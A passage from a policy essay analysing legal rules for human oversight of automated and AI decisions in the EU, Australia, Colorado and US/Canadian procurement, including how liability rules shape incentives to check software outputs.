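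In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a loan applicant a low score, and a lender had turned the applicant down. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The ruling closed another legal gap, because otherwise only the lender would have had to explain the scoring method, which it didn't know.

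The judgment shifts the burden of justifying a score to the company that produces it. It also gives legal weight to how closely lenders follow the score. The referring German court had found that a low score led to refusal of a consumer loan in almost all cases. If a lender often departed from the score for reasons in the applicant's file, SCHUFA would have a good argument that Article 22 does not apply to the score, so override rates could become evidence in court. But SCHUFA does not control those rates, and the lender has little reason to pay for careful reviews that mainly relieve SCHUFA of a duty.

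### Oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies that build high-risk systems to design them so that a person can understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. High-risk uses include deciding who is eligible for public benefits, scoring people's credit and pricing health insurance.

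These duties were supposed to start in August 2026. An amendment has postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses like those, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Neither article limits how many cases a reviewer may handle in a day. The act is more specific about systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. These confirmations leave a record that an auditor can count, whereas the requirement for "effective oversight" does not.

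The EU AI Act does not cover software that runs only on human-written rules, so Article 14 would not apply to a formula like Robodebt's, although Article 22 of the GDPR still could.

### Green's objection, and when review works

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms. Green argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, and that requiring it does harm in two ways. It makes a flawed system look acceptable, so an agency can adopt software it could not otherwise defend. It also moves blame from the agency and the vendor to the employee who approved the result, who becomes the moral crumple zone described earlier.

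Reviewers may also lack the time, context or skills to do more than approve the computer's advice, as Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) noted in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a report for the Council of Europe.

From 2014, Poland's job centers used a questionnaire and a scoring formula to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Staff could change the result, but they did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to research by the Polish digital-rights group Panoptykon. Their reasons for not changing it included lack of time and fear of trouble with supervisors. Nobody had shown that the formula was accurate enough to justify so few changes.

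Some evidence also supports human review. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide whether to investigate reports of child neglect or abuse, with help from a model that estimates the risk to the child. A technical fault made the system display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that the screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. The screeners did not know about the fault, but they had the details of the call and could look up the family's records, which gave them an independent basis for disagreeing.

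Green's objection therefore applies most strongly to rules that require only a person's approval. The WISeR requirement that a clinician review each refusal and the PACT Act's statement that automation of veterans' benefits should not be end-to-end both have this weakness. Neither specifies how much review is enough. A reviewer who has time, evidence the system lacks and permission to disagree can catch errors, as the Allegheny screeners did, but an agency would have to test whether its own reviewers catch them.

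An agency can test its human review by planting files with known errors among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 5 out of 50, the review is mostly a formality. The agency should also plant files where the system is right, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch all 50 errors. Article 14 of the EU AI Act and Article 22 of the GDPR do not require either test.

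Green proposes requiring agencies to justify an algorithm before adopting it, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then to submit that justification to public scrutiny. This puts the burden of proof on the agency while it can still decide against using the algorithm. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, similarly argues that a reviewer at the end of the process sees the results of choices about goals and data that others made much earlier. For example, a reviewer who checked every Robodebt calculation against the formula would have approved nearly all of them, because the flaw was in the formula itself.

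### Australia still has no general law

Australia's Royal Commission into Robodebt recommended in July 2023 that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. By late 2026, the country had neither. *Use of automated decision making by government*, a consultation paper from the Attorney-General's Department, counted 46 provisions in primary legislation that authorize automated decisions, only some of which include safeguards.

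The government held a consultation on the idea, and in July 2026 it gave the Attorney-General the job of developing a framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. In September the department was still consulting. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, then introduced a bill that would require human oversight of high-risk decisions and a power to override them, a right to fast review, and a public register of systems. The government is unlikely to support it, according to Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026), and OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) records no progress since she introduced it.

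A narrower duty starts on December 10, 2026. Organizations covered by the Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies what kinds of decisions computer programs make alone or contribute to substantially, and what kinds of personal information the programs use, as the law firm Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making* explains. Disclosure helps people who want to contest a decision, and agencies could disclose much more. When the information commissioner's office looked at the websites of 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions, only four disclosed that they did so. But adding a paragraph to a privacy policy takes an agency little effort and does not make anyone check a decision.

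Since November 2025, aged-care assessors in Australia have visited older people, entered the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool, and received a funding level they cannot change. ANAO's *Aged care single assessment system* notes that the tool is a fixed rule. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that a Senate inquiry heard the decision to remove assessors' power to override the tool was made in the run-up to the 2024–25 budget.

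The health department has a reasonable argument for standardization: money for aged care is limited, and two people with the same needs should not get different support because one had a more generous assessor. The bail studies found large differences of that kind between judges. But the assessor has already visited the person, which is the expensive part of checking the result. If the assessor can see that the result is wrong and has to submit it anyway, the older person must ask for a review to get it corrected.

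By mid-2026, the department had received 834 such requests. Aged Care Guide gives outcomes for some of them. Reviewers upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, while 215 requests were withdrawn and 102 had no legal standing. Reviewers therefore changed or set aside 59 percent of the decisions they ruled on, but as with the insurance appeals, this share doesn't measure how often decisions are wrong.

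The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on October 26 that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The Ombudsman did not test how often the results were wrong. The department pointed to 22,000 live trials in 2023, but these used earlier versions of the tool. The Ombudsman recommended letting officials replace clinically inappropriate results, but the government plans only to allow reviews in exceptional circumstances, starting in January 2027. The Senate has passed a bill to restore the assessors' judgment, but the lower house had not passed it by July.

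Other automation has continued in the meantime. Brookes (2026) reported in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* that the employment department was due to resume some of its suspended severe welfare penalties in late October. The department had begun the suspensions more than two years earlier because of software errors and failures to follow the law. Deloitte reviewed this penalty system in the report with the invented references.

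### Colorado divides the fault

Colorado's legislature passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The new law, signed in May 2026, applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. It covers technology that materially influences decisions about jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care, education or public benefits, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Under the law, the company that makes the technology is the developer and the organization that uses it is the deployer.

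Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* lets someone who gets an unfavorable decision ask for "meaningful human review", but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The version first introduced defined this as review by someone who is trained, has the power to override the decision, considers the available primary evidence and does "not default to the system output". That definition comes close to requiring verification, but the words "commercially reasonable" may weaken the requirement where verification is most expensive.

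Health insurers and hospitals are largely exempt from the review requirement, so it probably wouldn't cover a tool like nH Predict. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 a company that has broken it usually gets 60 days to fix the problem first. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. The department has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations", according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a submission from the US Chamber of Commerce. The Chamber complains that this promise isn't binding and wants at least a year to comply. A company that weighs the cost of reviewers against the chance of a penalty may still decide it can wait to comply.

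The rule on fault gives companies a stronger incentive. If a decision breaks the state's existing anti-discrimination law, the court divides fault between developer and deployer according to how much each contributed. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer had intended, advertised or agreed to. Neither can shift liability for its own conduct to the other by contract, though both may buy insurance. The law also does not assign any new share of fault to the victim, whom some of the mock jurors readily blamed.

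Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) predicts that these terms may lead companies to keep the risk assessments that the new law no longer requires. That is plausible for companies that expect lawsuits. But a rejected applicant sees only one decision, and discrimination by software often shows up only when someone compares thousands of decisions.

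### Product liability in Europe

The EU's new product liability directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and it explicitly includes software and AI. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can presume the defect or the causal link if the case is too technically complex for the person to prove it. If a manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that its product was defective.

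The directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover purely financial losses or discrimination by itself, so someone wrongly told they owe a welfare debt or unfairly refused a loan generally cannot claim under it.

The directive puts the cost on the manufacturer. An organization that only uses the software is not liable under the directive unless it substantially modifies the product, though patients may still sue it for negligence under national law. The European Commission proposed rules to make such claims easier in cases involving AI but withdrew them in 2025.

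### How each rule changes the reason to check

Suppose a clinic buys software that decides which patients get an urgent appointment. The software underestimates the risk for patients from one ethnic group, and some of them suffer permanent injuries while they wait. The injured patients could sue for discrimination in Colorado, and for injuries caused by a defective product in the EU. Suppose also that successful claims total $200,000 a year, and that a nurse could prevent all of them by comparing the software's low-urgency ratings with patients' records, at a cost of $60,000 a year.

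| Who pays for the harm | Clinic pays | Vendor pays | Does the check save the clinic money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract makes the vendor cover everything | $0 | $200,000 | No |
| Contract makes the clinic cover everything | $200,000 | $0 | Yes |
| Colorado, clinic 40 percent at fault | $80,000 | $120,000 | Yes |
| Colorado, clinic 25 percent at fault | $50,000 | $150,000 | No |
| EU directive, patients sue only the vendor | $0 | $200,000 | No |

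The check is worth far more than it costs, but under Colorado's rule the clinic gains from it only if its share of the fault exceeds 30 percent. The best reason to do the check is that a court would probably assign a larger share to a clinic that had skipped an easy one. The rule has the opposite effect on a clinic that would otherwise have agreed to cover all the vendor's losses, lowering its stake from $200,000 to $80,000, but it also gives the vendor a reason to fix the software.

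Insurance can remove much of this incentive. If a policy covers the clinic's $80,000 for a fixed premium, the nurse's check again saves the clinic no money, unless the insurer charges less to clinics that check.

The European rule makes the vendor liable for the whole $200,000, which gives it a reason to test its software on different groups of patients. Such testing is often the cheapest way to catch this kind of error. The rule does less to prevent errors that only the clinic can see, such as a rating based on an outdated record. For those, the vendor could require checks in its contract or try to recover some of the money from a careless clinic under national law. Patients are better protected in Europe if one of several companies responsible for the product goes bankrupt, because those companies are jointly and severally liable. Colorado's law does not create such liability, though it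 leaves existing rules in place.

### What governments must demand from vendors

An agency has the most power over a vendor before signing the contract. Santoro would require vendors to show at that stage how their systems stay within the government's limits.

US federal agencies follow two memos that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. One covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely impact, monitor it, train the people who operate it, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal. They must stop using any system that does not comply, unless they get a waiver. The other memo, on purchasing, tells agencies to write contracts that let them monitor and evaluate performance regularly and that stop vendors from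 training public models on the government's private data without consent. It leaves liability for harm largely to each contract.

These rules would have caught some of the failures described earlier. Testing WISeR's vendors properly before January 2026 would have revealed that Innovaccer's software was unfinished. But the definition of AI excludes systems that follow only human-written rules, such as the VA's system for survivors' benefits. The agency's chief AI officer can also waive the safeguards. That officer's job includes promoting AI, so one who wants to show progress has a reason to grant a waiver, although the agency must report it and publish a summary.

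Canada's directive also covers systems that follow fixed rules. Before using a system, an agency must complete a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels, and publish the result. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. The agency must test the system for bias and errors. If it buys the software, it must also keep the right to access and test it and to let outsiders audit it, so an auditor can look for errors even if the agency doesn't want to find any. Like the American memos, the directive does not make the vendor pay for the harm its system causes.

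Low prices, by contrast, can encourage agencies to adopt AI without testing it. In August 2025, the US government's purchasing agency announced that OpenAI would provide ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 each for a year, and Google offered Gemini for 47 cents. These are general assistants, so the offers do not put software in charge of benefits, and the low prices let agencies try a product without committing much money. But staff can use an assistant to summarize a claim or draft a refusal, and a cheaper license does not reduce the time needed to check its work. Testing it on 400 old files at half an hour each takes 200 hours of staff time. With a $1 license, paying for those hours is nearly the whole cost of adopting the product, and a manager under pressure to adopt AI can save almost all of that money by skipping the test.
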